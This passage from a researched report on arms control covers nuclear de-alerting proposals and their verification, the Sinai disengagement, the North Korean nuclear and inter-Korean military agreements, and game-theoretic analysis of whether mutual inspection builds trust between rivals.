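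| Short-range weapons at sea | Removed from surface ships and attack submarines | Removed from naval vessels |
| Short-range weapons affected | More than 4,000 | More than 10,000 |

The United States kept a few hundred bombs for aircraft in Western Europe. Bunn and Holloway compare Bush's move to GRIT, since he acted first and without conditions. He ran little risk, because he could have sent the short-range weapons back if the Soviet Union had not responded. He had also spoken to Gorbachev and Yeltsin that day and expected a positive reply. As commander-in-chief he could give the orders himself, without the Senate vote a treaty would have required.

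Each side could see some of what the other did. Satellites could photograph bombers on their airfields and rail-mobile missiles at their bases, but could not see inside buildings. The Minuteman II silos became easier to check as the United States emptied and destroyed them over the next six years. But neither side could count the short-range warheads the other withdrew. These weapons are small, no treaty had required either government to declare how many it had, and no inspectors watched the dismantling.

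Later talks did not close this gap. Congress helped pay for a building in Russia to store parts from dismantled warheads, and Yeltsin offered to let international inspectors account for the material. By 1998 the negotiators had not agreed on how the inspections would work, according to Bunn and Holloway. American officials have since said they doubt that Russia kept all its promises, but without an initial count they have little to compare its present stock with.

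The exchange was also less of a sacrifice than it looked. Bailey and Barish distinguish de-alerting, which slows the launch of a weapon its owner means to keep, from deactivation, which retires a weapon early. The Minuteman IIs were already due for destruction under START I, so standing them down was deactivation. By this definition, the United States de-alerted only its bombers and a small number of cruise missiles it removed from submarines and stored. The events of 1991 are therefore good evidence that rivals can quickly retire weapons they no longer want, but much weaker evidence that they will stand down the forces they rely on.

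### Changing the targets

In January 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin announced that by 30 May neither country would aim its strategic missiles at the other. This was easy to promise because it required almost nothing of either side, since missile crews could reload the old target coordinates within seconds, according to Blair and colleagues. Neither government could inspect the other's guidance computers.

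It did not even protect against an accidental Russian launch. A Russian missile fired without a programmed target would automatically switch back to its wartime target, which might be a silo in Montana or a command centre in Washington. Bailey and Barish, who disagreed with most of Blair and colleagues' other proposals, also thought the change could not be verified and could be reversed within minutes. Blair and Panofsky (2007) wrote that, contrary to popular belief, the two sides still aimed thousands of weapons at each other.

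### Buying a day or more

Blair and colleagues wanted measures that would take hours, days or weeks to reverse. They proposed that the United States go first, because it had the stronger forces and the more reliable command system. It would start with the weapons that most threatened Russian silos and command posts, storing the warheads from its 50 MX missiles and replacing 400 powerful submarine warheads with weaker ones. It would also disable about 500 Minuteman III missiles, store the warheads from eight submarines due for retirement, and halve the number of warheads on each remaining submarine missile. Submarines at sea would need at least 24 hours to prepare for launch.

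Russia would then remove or immobilise many of its silo-based missiles, take the warheads off 15 submarines, and disable the launchers of its truck-mounted missiles so that restoring them would take at least a few hours. Its submarines would also need 24 hours. Blair and colleagues thought the two countries could do most of this in a year or two.

The plan left each side with weapons that the other could not easily find. The United States would have six submarines at sea, each carrying 24 missiles with four warheads apiece, or 576 warheads in all. Russia would have between 128 and 400 warheads on two submarines and another 9 to 18 on trucks hidden in the countryside. These forces would have to wait before firing, but they could survive an attack and retaliate.

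The simplest measure is to pin open the switches that let a missile's engines ignite. To reverse it, a maintenance crew has to enter each silo, take out the pin and close the switch. Bailey and Barish thought such a measure could be undone within hours, and suspected that a missile might have a backup system the other side did not know about. Satellites cannot see the pins, but inspectors could check some of them on short-notice visits. Blair and colleagues suggested adding electronic seals that would send a satellite signal if anyone tampered with them.

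Removing warheads takes much longer to reverse. Putting them back would take weeks, according to Blair and colleagues, and satellites would detect the work. Inspectors could confirm that a missile carried no warheads by using START I procedures, which let them count the objects on top of a missile while a cover hid the design. But they could not rule out a secret stock of spare warheads.

Removing warheads also creates new targets. An attacker can destroy warheads stored at a few depots with a few weapons, but would need hundreds to destroy warheads spread over hundreds of silos. Spreading the warheads over many depots makes them harder to guard against thieves. Russian experts said their country lacked the storage space anyway, and considered other methods, such as immobilising the heavy silo lids or removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight. *From Nuclear Deterrence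 to Mutual Safety*, a 1997 article, proposed placing heavy objects on the lids and taking out the explosive charges that blow them open. Bailey and Barish replied that a crew could clear a blocked lid with its own explosives.

### Reassurance instead of deterrence

Steinbruner (2000), in *Renovating Arms Control through Reassurance*, argued for taking all nuclear weapons off alert. He thought that the United States and Russia had more than enough weapons to deter a deliberate attack, and that keeping forces ready for this purpose had made accidental war more likely. The imbalance between the two countries increased this risk, because Russia's weaker forces and patchy warning system gave it more reason to fear a surprise attack, and American precision weapons could threaten it even without nuclear warheads.

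Steinbruner argued that arms control should limit how states operate their weapons as well as how many they have. He wanted the parties to monitor each other's alert status jointly, by methods that nobody could bypass or fool. They would also promise to use nuclear weapons only in proportionate retaliation for a nuclear attack, and accept limits on the first use of conventional weapons.

Steinbruner proposed starting with shared missile tracking. A country that can see no missiles are coming has no reason to launch its own, so better Russian radar coverage would make Americans safer. The two governments had agreed in September 1998 to set up a joint centre, but Russia suspended the work during the Kosovo crisis. Steinbruner thought Russia would have to become almost an equal partner in the American tracking system before it could trust the data. This is a weakness in the proposal, since the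 system would matter most in a crisis, when the two countries would also need the most trust.

His best example of a low-alert force was China's, which had only about 20 missiles that could reach the United States and did not routinely keep them on alert. The United States could have destroyed them on any normal day, but Chinese leaders had apparently decided that this was less risky than running their forces as the Americans and Russians did.

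### The race to restore readiness

Bailey and Barish argued that de-alerting would make a nuclear attack more tempting. A missile that can launch quickly may escape before an enemy's warheads reach it, while a disabled one stays in its silo. If a crisis begins after two rivals have disabled their missiles, each has to worry that the other will restore its missiles first and attack.

A cautious government might hesitate to restore its forces because that would look like preparing for war. Bailey and Barish quote Senator Bob Smith, who said that de-alerting should therefore count as "a permanent act of disarmament". If the rival expects this hesitation, it has more reason to move first. If neither side hesitates, both race to restore their forces, and neither knows whether the other will stop once its missiles are ready.

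The race could begin long before a crisis. Each military would want to practise restoring its missiles and to do it faster than its rival. Crews in a hurry might neglect safety and security. A military that did not practise would avoid this problem but might be unable to restore its weapons when it needed them. Inspectors meant to reassure both sides might not help, since a frightened government would probably treat them as enemy agents and restrict their access.

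Supporters of de-alerting have three replies. If both sides need equal time to restore their forces, neither has a built-in advantage. If each side can see the other begin restoring its forces, it can begin too. And if each keeps a small force that can survive an attack, finishing first gains little.

A made-up example can test the first two. Countries A and B each have 300 single-warhead missiles in silos, all off alert, and A secretly starts putting its missiles back on alert. Either country can restore 30 missiles an hour if their switches are pinned, or 20 a day if their warheads are in storage. The third column gives the time B needs to notice what A is doing and decide to follow.

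| Measure | A's speed | B's delay | A's ready missiles when B starts | B's ready missiles when A finishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned switches, checked by occasional visits | 30 an hour | 12 hours | 300 | 0 |
| Pinned switches with electronic seals | 30 an hour | 2 hours | 60 | 240 |
| Stored warheads, watched by satellite | 20 a day | 3 days | 60 | 240 |
| Stored warheads, with A twice as fast | 40 a day | 3 days | 120 | 90 |

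In the first case, A finishes after ten hours, two hours before B begins, so their equal speeds do not help B. Seals that quickly raise the alarm reduce A's lead to 60 missiles. With stored warheads, A's lead is also 60 missiles, even though B takes three days to respond, because A has done only a fifth of its work by then. A stand-down is therefore safer when restoring the weapons takes much longer than noticing and responding. It is also safer when both sides restore their weapons at the same speed. In the last row, where A is faster, it finishes in seven and a half days, when B has restored fewer than a third of its missiles.

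In the same example, these two replies fail if B keeps its 300 warheads in five depots. A needs only five missiles to destroy the depots, and at 20 a day it will have five ready after six hours. B would still need almost three days before it could respond. If A attacked then, B would lose the use of its land-based missiles, even though the process of readying missiles was slow, visible and evenly matched.

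B's main protection is then the third reply, its submarines. If B has 576 warheads at sea, as the United States would under the plan of Blair and colleagues, A could destroy every depot and silo and still expect retaliation a day later. Bailey and Barish doubted that this would be enough. A first strike might kill B's leaders or cut its communications, and to receive orders, submarines might have to come closer to the surface, where an enemy could find them more easily. B would therefore need its commanders and radio links, as well as its submarines, to survive the first day of a war.

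This reply works better for the United States than for Russia. In 1997 Russia typically had only two of its 26 missile submarines on patrol, so an enemy that found and sank one would have destroyed half of its force at sea. Russia would have to send more submarines and mobile missiles out of their bases before it could safely disable its silos. The United States might see that as a threat, but it would make both countries safer if it let Russia stop relying on quick launches.

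### Accident or attack

Much of the dispute depends on whether a mistaken launch is more likely than a deliberate attack. Blair and colleagues thought a surprise attack was already a remote possibility, and pointed to the poor state of Russia's forces as a reason to worry about a mistaken launch. Only a third of Russia's modern early-warning radars worked. Utility managers had cut off power to nuclear installations over unpaid bills, and thieves had disrupted operations at nuclear weapons centres by stealing communications cables for their copper.

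Bailey and Barish replied that the 1995 Norwegian rocket incident showed the warning system working properly, since Russian leaders raised their readiness, checked the evidence and did not fire. They also cited General Eugene Habiger, the head of American strategic forces, who had visited Russian storage sites and called their security "excellent". But security at storage sites cannot prevent a president from believing a false radar report. The incident gives some support to both sides, because the procedures worked but left only a few minutes to spare.

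Even a small annual risk becomes serious if it continues long enough. Science for Peace, a Canadian group, gives the example of a 1 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that an attack is under way. Over thirty years, that comes to about 26 per cent. Nobody knows the real figure, and a wrong conclusion would not necessarily lead to a launch.

The group's preferred remedy avoids much of the argument over inspection. A government could keep its missiles ready to fire but decide never to launch them on warning. It would then be less likely to start a war by mistake, whether or not its rival believed it, so it would not need verification or a matching step. However, the rival's missiles would remain just as prone to a mistaken launch, and a frightened leader could abandon the policy in an instant. The government would also have to accept that an attack might destroy its silos, so it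 too would need forces that could survive one.

### Alert forces in 2025 and 2026

The United States and Russia never adopted the broader proposals. In 2017 each still had about 900 weapons ready to launch within minutes, according to Wright's *We've Said It, the Post Says It, Now SciAm Too* (2017). The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that about 2,100 warheads worldwide were on high alert in January 2025, nearly all of them American or Russian. The two estimates may not cover the same weapons, so they do not show that the number has grown. In recent years, Congress has repeatedly passed defence laws forbidding the American military from lowering the alert level of its land-based missiles.

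China has moved away from the low-alert posture that Steinbruner admired. In December 2025 the US Defense Department reported that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into new silos and was working on the ability to launch on warning. Steinbruner had warned that China might reconsider its posture if the United States built missile defences. The United States has since built them, though China may also have had other reasons.

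A new stand-down would also be harder to check than the one Blair and colleagues designed. They relied on the inspections that START I allowed, but American and Russian inspectors no longer visit each other's missile bases. Each country could still use satellites to watch for the slow work of putting warheads back on missiles, but neither could check the other's pins or guidance batteries without first negotiating renewed access to the silos.

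## Matched steps in Sinai and Korea, 1974–2026

When rival armies pull back, each side worries that the other will return first, just as it does when missile forces come off alert. Egypt and Israel dealt with this in the Sinai desert by putting distance and foreign observers between their troops, and that arrangement lasted. North Korea and its opponents later traded steps over its nuclear programme, and in 2018 the two Koreas removed some of their border posts and inspected each other's work, but neither effort lasted.

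### Two armies in the desert

When the war of October 1973 ended, neither Egypt nor Israel could comfortably keep its forces where they were. An Israeli force west of the Suez Canal had surrounded Egypt's Third Army, which depended on supplies that United Nations troops checked. Vannoni (1998), in *Sensors in the Sinai*, a study for the American weapons laboratory Sandia, cites an Egyptian field marshal's count of 452 incidents between the ceasefire and the first disengagement. Israel needed about 100,000 troops to hold its position, and with so many reservists away from work, its economy ran at 70 per cent of capacity.

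Under the *Separation of Forces Agreement Between Israel and Egypt* (1974), Israel withdrew to high ground about 20 kilometres east of the Suez Canal. UN troops occupied a buffer zone 6 to 10 kilometres wide between the armies. Each army had a limited-force zone of similar width on its side of the buffer, where it could keep no more than 7,000 troops, 30 tanks and 72 artillery pieces. The armies completed the move within the 40 days allowed.

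Israel had given back less than a tenth of Sinai. Henry Kissinger, the American Secretary of State who mediated, preferred a modest withdrawal soon to a general settlement that might never happen. He hoped each side would get used to bargaining and see that restraint brought rewards.

The second step was harder because it involved the Giddi and Mitla passes, the main route through the hills for a large mechanised army, and oil fields that supplied about half of Israel's needs. Israel also had an electronic listening station at the Giddi Pass. In March 1975 Shimon Peres, the Israeli defence minister, objected that the proposed withdrawal would leave Israel with only six hours' warning of an attack, half of the twelve it needed.

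In September, Egypt and Israel agreed to terms printed in the United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General* (1975). Israel would leave the passes and the oil fields, and Egypt would let non-military Israeli cargo through the canal. Both sides promised not to use force or blockade. The buffer zone grew to four times its former area. Each limited-force zone could now hold up to 8,000 troops, 75 tanks and 72 artillery pieces, but neither side could place weapons within range of the other's line. An army would have to move its guns forward, where observers might see them, before it could bombard the other side.

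Israel and Egypt accepted matching force limits, but Israel's concessions were harder to reverse. It gave up land and oil wells that it could regain only by attacking, while Egypt could have stopped Israeli cargo with a single order. The United States partly compensated for this by promising aid and help with Israel's oil supply.

### Handing over the ground

A protocol, published in another United Nations *Report of the Secretary-General* (1975), set the timetable almost hour by hour. In most of the southern area, UN troops began entering on 24 November 1975. Israeli forces left at noon on 30 November, and the UN handed the area to Egypt at noon the next day. In the north, the armies moved sector by sector until 22 February 1976.

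For that one day in November, only the UN held the ground, much like the trusted third party in a fair exchange. UN troops could not have stopped a determined army from returning, but they kept the two armies apart. Because each stage covered one area, the honest side would have lost only that area if the other had cheated.

Egypt also accepted limits on its use of the land. Its army could not enter the southern area. Egyptian civilians could live and work there, with 700 police, but everyone had to enter through UN checkpoints.

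### Watching the passes

Israel did not want to rely on the UN alone, because in 1967 Egypt had told an earlier UN force to leave Sinai and war had followed within weeks. Israel asked for Americans in the passes, and Egypt agreed. According to *Genesis of the U.S. Sinai Support Mission*, an official American account, Kissinger accepted the role only when it became clear there would be no agreement without it. Congress, wary of foreign commitments after Vietnam, took a month to approve sending up to 200 civilians.

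The terms addressed what had gone wrong in 1967 by preventing either Egypt or Israel from dismissing the Americans on its own. The United States would withdraw its people if both governments asked, and could also do so if it thought they were in danger or no longer needed.

Israel kept its listening station in the Giddi Pass, and Egypt built one nearby. The two stations gave early warning of large preparations far behind the front. The Americans watched the passes from three stations of their own and four fields of sensors at the entrances. American officials also stood at the gate of each listening station day and night, more than a decade before inspectors did the same at Soviet and American missile factories. In their first inspection, the Americans found several forbidden weapons at the Israeli station. Israel removed them before a second visit three days later.

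Most of the sensors detected vibrations in the ground. Technicians buried them in rows of three running away from the road. Heavier vehicles set off sensors farther from the road, which gave a rough idea of their weight. Observers then tried to identify the vehicle with binoculars, a telescope or a night-vision device. This visual check was necessary because permitted traffic, low-flying aircraft, animals or Bedouin herders caused almost all of the roughly 200 sensor activations a day. If the observers saw a violation, the base camp sent the same message to Egypt, Israel and the UN at the same time, and it could arrive within five minutes.

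American aircraft photographed the buffer and limited-force zones every seven to ten days, and either side or the UN could ask for an earlier flight. The United States gave the results to both sides and the UN. Under the 1974 arrangement, the UN force had seen the photographs only when one side complained. Now its inspectors could use them to decide where to look, and Vannoni reports that their inspections became much more effective.

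Egypt and Israel could also send their own reconnaissance planes as far as the middle of the buffer zone. They took turns, a day at a time, with a half-hour break in between so that their planes would not meet. On the ground, UN teams inspected the limited-force zones every two weeks, along with an officer from the side being inspected. If either government asked for an extra inspection, the UN had to carry it out within 24 hours and tell both governments what it found.

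### What the outsiders added

Between February 1976 and January 1980 the Americans reported 90 violations. They attributed 67 to Israel, 2 to Egypt and the rest to unidentified aircraft or people. Israel's count was higher partly because the eastern sensors lay right beside the Israeli lines. Some American operators believed that both sides broke the rules on purpose, to test whether the system worked and whether the Americans would report each side equally.

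A commission of Egyptian and Israeli representatives, with a UN chairman, settled all 90 cases. It usually met monthly, but either side could call a meeting within 24 hours. Some early alarms were mistakes. Egyptian blasting at a building site and Israeli target practice each made the other side fear that fighting had resumed, until the Americans explained the noise.

Ensio Siilasvuo, the Finnish general who led the UN force, thought the Americans had added very little security. He wrote that they watched a tiny part of the desert with equipment more old-fashioned than Israel's. The American government's auditors partly agreed. GAO's *An Evaluation of the U.S. Early Warning System in the Sinai* (1977) found that the mission had met its terms, but concluded, in a passage Vannoni quotes, that the surveillance mattered less than having Americans there.

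Vannoni replies that the passes were the most important part of the desert, and that simple equipment was an advantage. The sensors were unclassified and their radio signals were not encrypted, so neither side had much reason to think the Americans were using them to spy. An invader would also have had to drive past American civilians and risk a quarrel with Washington. Such a quarrel would have harmed either country, because Israel relied on American aid and Egypt was moving away from the Soviet Union and wanted American help.

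The monitors deserve only part of the credit for the peace that followed. In July 1979, four months after Egypt and Israel signed a peace treaty, Soviet opposition ended the UN force's mandate. Both governments asked the Americans to take over its inspections, and in 1982 a new multinational force replaced the Americans. The arrangement survived both changes, so it probably did not depend on particular inspectors. Siilasvuo had made a similar point in May 1978, when the Israeli president asked him whether Israel could trust the Egyptians. The general answered that he would not trust anybody, and advised Israel to build relations that would make it in Egypt's interest to comply.

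### Action for action

On 19 September 2005, after two years of argument over North Korea's nuclear programme, the two Koreas, the United States, China, Russia and Japan issued a joint statement. Their delegates stood and applauded, according to RFE/RL (2005). North Korea committed itself to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and to readmitting international inspectors. The parties agreed to proceed in phases on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action" (U.S. State Department, *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks*, 2005).

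The principle left open which action came first. The next day North Korea said it expected a nuclear power reactor before it would disarm, while the United States wanted disarmament first. Baruch and Gromyko had a similar dispute in 1946. The parties agreed on specific pairs of steps only after North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006.

| Date | North Korea | The other parties |
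|---|---|---|
| July 2007 | Shut down its plants at Yongbyon and readmitted inspectors | First 50,000 tonnes of fuel oil, after the release of about $25 million in frozen funds |
| From November 2007 | Began disabling three plants under American supervision | More fuel oil and equipment, towards a total worth a million tonnes of oil |
| June 2008 | Handed over a declaration of its plutonium programme and blew up a cooling tower | The United States lifted some trade restrictions and began taking North Korea off its list of state sponsors of terrorism |
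| October 2008 | Resumed disabling, which it had halted in August | The United States completed the removal from the list |

Some of these steps were easier to reverse than others. The United States could not take back fuel oil that North Korea had burned, but it could put North Korea back on the terrorism list, and did so in 2017. The Americans designed the disabling work so that North Korea would need about a year to undo it. The televised demolition of the reactor's cooling tower looked impressive, but North Korea restarted the reactor in 2013 without rebuilding the tower.

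One disabling step even made a breakout easier. To disable the reactor, technicians unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods, which contained plutonium. The rods were safe from diversion while inspectors watched them. North Korea expelled the inspectors in April 2009, extracted the plutonium, and announced that November that it had finished.

A dispute over verification caused the breakdown. North Korea had declared how much plutonium it had made, and the United States wanted inspectors to check the figure by taking samples at the plants. Traces in the reactor and its waste can show how long and how hard the reactor ran, and therefore roughly how much plutonium it produced. Without samples, inspectors could watch the plants close but could not tell how much plutonium they had already produced. McCloy had found the same gap in Zorin's position in 1961.

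When the United States took North Korea off its terrorism list in October 2008, American negotiators believed North Korea had agreed to sampling. In November North Korea said it had agreed only to site visits, a review of documents and interviews with technicians. Talks in Beijing that December ended without a written protocol, and the United States said fuel deliveries would stop. By then North Korea had received about three-quarters of the promised energy aid.

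North Korea had promised to make a declaration and disable plants in this phase, and it argued that detailed verification belonged to a later phase, in return for further concessions. The Americans thought a declaration was worth little if nobody could check it. The principle of "action for action" could not settle the dispute, because the parties had never agreed whether inspection was one of the actions being traded or a condition for all of them.

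American suspicion of the declaration proved justified. It had covered only plutonium, and in November 2010 North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a uranium enrichment plant with what they said were 2,000 centrifuges. But even the protocol the Americans wanted would have left a way to cheat, because sampling at Yongbyon's plutonium plants might not have revealed an enrichment programme elsewhere.

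### Eleven guard posts on each side

In September 2018 the defence ministers of the two Koreas signed a much smaller military agreement. It stopped large exercises near the border, restricted flights above it and set up buffer zones at sea. Each side also agreed to withdraw from 11 guard posts in the Demilitarized Zone, the strip about four kilometres wide that has separated their armies since 1953. They chose posts within a kilometre of a post on the other side, where an accidental exchange of fire was most likely. Each side destroyed ten and kept one, empty and disarmed, as a historical relic.

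South and North Korea gave up the same number of guard posts in the Demilitarized Zone, but the South had about 60 and the North about 160, so the South gave up 18 per cent of its posts and the North 7 per cent. South Korean critics objected to this, although the South had better cameras and sensors for watching the border without posts.

The two sides also disarmed the Joint Security Area at Panmunjom, where their soldiers stand face to face. In October 2018 they cleared mines from it, then removed the weapons and guard posts, leaving 35 unarmed guards on each side. The American-led United Nations Command, which runs the southern half, helped them check the result.

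The two Koreas inspected each other's guard posts without a third party. On the morning of 12 December, 11 South Korean teams of seven people walked across the border along newly cut paths, one to each northern site. In the afternoon, 11 North Korean teams crossed to the southern sites. Soldiers from the two sides shook hands and shared cigarettes. A few days later, South Korea's defence ministry announced that the northern posts could no longer serve any military purpose.

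That conclusion later came under suspicion. In November 2023 North Korean soldiers returned to the sites and quickly began to restore them, which led people in South Korea to ask whether underground positions had survived. South Korea's Board of Audit and Inspection examined the military's 2018 inspection, and in March 2025 it asked prosecutors to investigate six people, including two former defence ministers, over claims that inspectors had not checked properly for underground facilities. The request does not prove those claims, and the audit began under a conservative government that disliked its predecessor's agreement. But a team that spends part of one day at a demolished bunker, with no right to return, has little chance of ruling out a tunnel beneath it.

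The agreement collapsed over a satellite launch rather than the guard posts. North Korea launched the spy satellite, which the agreement did not forbid, on 21 November 2023. South Korea responded by suspending the restrictions on flights, which had kept its reconnaissance aircraft and drones away from the border. The next day North Korea abandoned the whole agreement. Within days it put troops and heavy weapons back at the guard posts, and its guards at Panmunjom began carrying pistols again. South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement in June 2024, after the North had sent hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish across the border.

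President Lee Jae-myung, who took office in Seoul in June 2025, tried to reverse the process. That month South Korea switched off the loudspeakers that broadcast propaganda into the North, and North Korea stopped its own broadcasts the next day. In August Lee promised to restore the military agreement in stages and to begin without waiting for the North. This resembled Osgood's GRIT, but Kim Yo Jong, the sister of North Korea's leader, dismissed his overtures. In November South Korea proposed military talks about where the border ran. In February 2026 its unification minister said the government would seek to restore the no-fly zone, again without a matching promise from the North.

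### When one side doubted the other

| | Sinai | Six-Party Talks | Inter-Korean agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical step | One area of desert | A plant disabled or a delivery of fuel | 11 guard posts at once |
| Reversal | An advance across a watched buffer zone | About a year for the disabled plants, by design | Days |
| Observers | The UN, the United States and both armies | International inspectors and American technicians | Each other, for one day, with the UN Command at Panmunjom |
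| Procedure for doubts | An extra inspection or a commission meeting within 24 hours | No agreed protocol | A planned joint military committee that never met |

The guard posts were the safest thing to trade because losing ten of them would hardly have weakened either side. For the same reason, removing them showed little about whether either government would keep a promise to give up something important. The land in Sinai was worth far more, but Israel could risk giving it up because an Egyptian army would have had to cross a zone empty of troops and full of observers before it could use the land.

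Egypt and Israel could also deal with suspicion without threatening the rest of their agreement. A government that heard explosions could ask for an inspection. In Korea the only strong responses were to withhold the next promised benefit, suspend a clause or walk out, so each doubt put the whole bargain at risk. The 2018 agreement made this worse by keeping South Korean aircraft back from the border, which reduced what they could see. In Sinai both sides could fly up to the middle of the buffer zone.

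Better procedures might still not have saved either Korean agreement. Tanks in a mountain pass are much easier to find than centrifuges in a building. Egypt also got its land back by complying, while North Korea's leaders probably thought nuclear weapons kept them in power, which mattered more to them than any delivery of fuel oil.

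## Whether mutual inspection builds trust

General Siilasvuo, who had spent years running inspections in Sinai, told Israel's president that he would not trust anybody. His advice fits the view that inspection makes trust unnecessary, because a state that can see whether its rival is cheating does not have to guess at the rival's character. Governments often defend agreements this way. In 2015 John Kerry, the American Secretary of State, said that no sentence of the nuclear agreement with Iran "depends on promises or trust" (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016, *Trust or verification?*).

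The claim that inspection can substitute for trust requires only that inspectors catch cheating in time. Another claim is that inspection creates trust, so that rivals who have watched each other for long enough come to expect good behaviour even where they cannot watch. This second claim requires evidence that governments have changed their minds about each other because of inspection. Reagan's slogan at the signing of the INF Treaty, "trust, but verify", blurs the two claims.

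### What a rival reveals by accepting inspectors

In *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, the political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000) worked out when a state's actions should improve a rival's opinion of it. An action does so only if it is a costly signal, meaning a step that a state planning to exploit its rival would be less willing to take than a trustworthy one. In Kydd's model, a trustworthy state has the payoffs of the stag hunt, and an exploiter has those of the prisoner's dilemma.

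Suppose a government thinks there is a 0.4 chance that its rival is trustworthy. It believes that trustworthy rivals accept inspection with probability 0.9 and exploiters with probability 0.3. Of 100 such rivals, 40 would be trustworthy and 36 of those would accept, while 18 of the 60 exploiters would accept. If the rival accepts, Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, therefore gives

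(0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3) = 0.36 / 0.54 ≈ 0.67.

This is above one half, the threshold at which restraint makes sense in the plain stag hunt. These variations show that the result depends on the gap between the two acceptance rates.

| Trustworthy rivals accept | Exploiters accept | Estimate if the rival accepts | Estimate if it refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.67 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
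| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.47 | 0.36 |

In the third row, the inspections are so easy to fool that exploiters accept them as readily as anyone, and the government learns nothing. In the last row, even trustworthy rivals usually refuse, perhaps because they have other secrets to protect, so a refusal is weak evidence of cheating.

The threshold, however, applies to the chance that the rival will show restraint, and even a trustworthy rival may arm out of fear. With a 0.67 chance that the rival is trustworthy, and trustworthy rivals showing restraint only three times in four, the chance of restraint is 0.67 × 0.75, or about one half. The government can ease the rival's fear and raise that chance by accepting inspectors itself, which is a reason for inspection to be mutual.

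Clean reports can raise the estimate further. Suppose an exploiter cheats continuously and each inspection has an even chance of catching it. Only one exploiter in eight would pass three inspections, so three clean reports raise the estimate from 0.67 to 0.94. But an exploiter that expects inspectors to catch it may comply for as long as they stay. It will then pass every inspection, and the estimate should remain at 0.67. The more inspection removes the need for trust by deterring cheating, the less a rival's compliance reveals about what it would do without inspectors. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* finds that strict reciprocity involves a similar tension between getting a rival to cooperate now and building trust for later.

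### Tests too small to mean much

Kydd argued that trustworthy states can always reassure each other if they choose the right stakes for a first test. Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, examined this claim in an experiment with 321 people at Purdue University, nearly all undergraduates. Pairs of players chose twice whether to cooperate. Trustworthy players had the payoffs of the stag hunt, and untrustworthy players had those of the prisoner's dilemma. Each player knew their own type and the chance that the other was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The first round was worth between 0.2 and 2 times as much as the second.

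In the second round, an exploiter earned $1 for betraying a cooperative partner, 67 cents if both cooperated, 33 cents if neither did, and nothing for cooperating alone. Betrayal therefore gained it about a third of a dollar, whatever its partner did. If the first round is worth α times as much, betrayal there gains α/3. The exploiter could instead cooperate first, in the hope of betraying a trusting partner later for $1 instead of 33 cents. If the partner is trustworthy with probability t, and trustworthy players cooperate until someone betrays them, this patience is worth 2t/3. An exploiter therefore gives itself away in the first round only if

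α > 2t.

When t is one third, the first round has to be worth more than two thirds as much as the second for the test to work. Under the same assumptions, it also has to be worth less than twice as much as the second, or trustworthy players won't take the risk. This supports the earlier objection that a patient exploiter would match Osgood's small first steps.

The players behaved partly as Kydd predicted. Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative opening moves when the first round was worth least, but nearly 85 per cent when it was worth most. Players recognised this, and trusted a cooperative partner more when the first round had been worth more.

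The players cooperated much less than the theory implies, though. Even with a two-thirds chance that the other player was trustworthy, pairs of trustworthy players both cooperated in the second round at most 54 per cent of the time. When the chance was one third, such pairs failed to cooperate together 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even at middling stakes. When a rational trustworthy player should have opened by cooperating, 43 per cent of trustworthy players did not. Those who held back judged their partners correctly 65 per cent of the time, compared with 79 per cent for those who cooperated.

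Governments have more experience than students and far more to lose, so the percentages do not apply to arms control. But historians and political scientists have found similar habits among leaders. *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* argues that distrustful policymakers may dismiss a rival's cooperative signals, and recommends step-by-step agreements that test the rival's good faith at limited risk. The experiment suggests that such steps can help, but very suspicious governments may need several, each large enough to make cheating tempting.

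### Enough openness, but not too much

A state with nothing to hide about its weapons may still refuse inspectors because transparency can make it less secure. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, consider this transparency–security trade-off the main obstacle to agreement. In their model, country B may try to arm in secret. Country A can offer B a deal or respond to the danger by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming too. An agreement would save both countries the cost of B's arming and A's response, and A could use part of the saving to reward B for not arming.

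Some invented figures show how much A needs to see. A year of secret work costs B 1 unit and has a one-in-ten chance of producing a weapon worth 30. Cheating therefore gains B an average of 0.1 × 30 − 1, or 2. The most A can offer for compliance is worth 5. B loses this reward if it gets the weapon, since it will then reveal it, or if the work fails but A detects it. If A detects failed work with probability τ, cheating does not pay as long as

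5(0.1 + 0.9τ) ≥ 2,

which means τ ≥ ⅓. If the weapon were worth 45, A would need to detect two thirds of failed attempts.

A may be able to detect enough from outside, with satellites and spies, but if not, B has to let inspectors in. Inspectors who look for a banned weapon may also learn how B guards its bases, and the more they see, the better A would do in an attack. At some point A would gain more by using this knowledge than by keeping the agreement. If A needs a detection rate of one third, the two can find a level of inspection that suits both if B becomes dangerously exposed only at a rate of one half, but not if B becomes dangerously exposed at one fifth.

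Coe and Vaynman conclude from this that if inspection revealed nothing useful to an attacker, rivals could always reach an agreement, however quickly B could arm and however slowly A could respond. With perfect inspection, A would see immediately if B started to arm. A would then be no worse off than without an agreement, because B would have armed anyway.

This conclusion is too optimistic for disarmament, because A gives up no weapons in the basic model. A state that has dismantled weapons may have too little time to respond, even with perfect inspection. Coe and Vaynman report similar results when both sides can arm, but how fast a real state can respond still depends on what it has dismantled.

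### Iraq, Britain and the Soviet Union

Misreading a refusal to cooperate with inspectors can have serious consequences, as it did in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, but it went on obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at sites of his Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both concealing the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA reportedly used inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss the danger of letting inspectors see too much.

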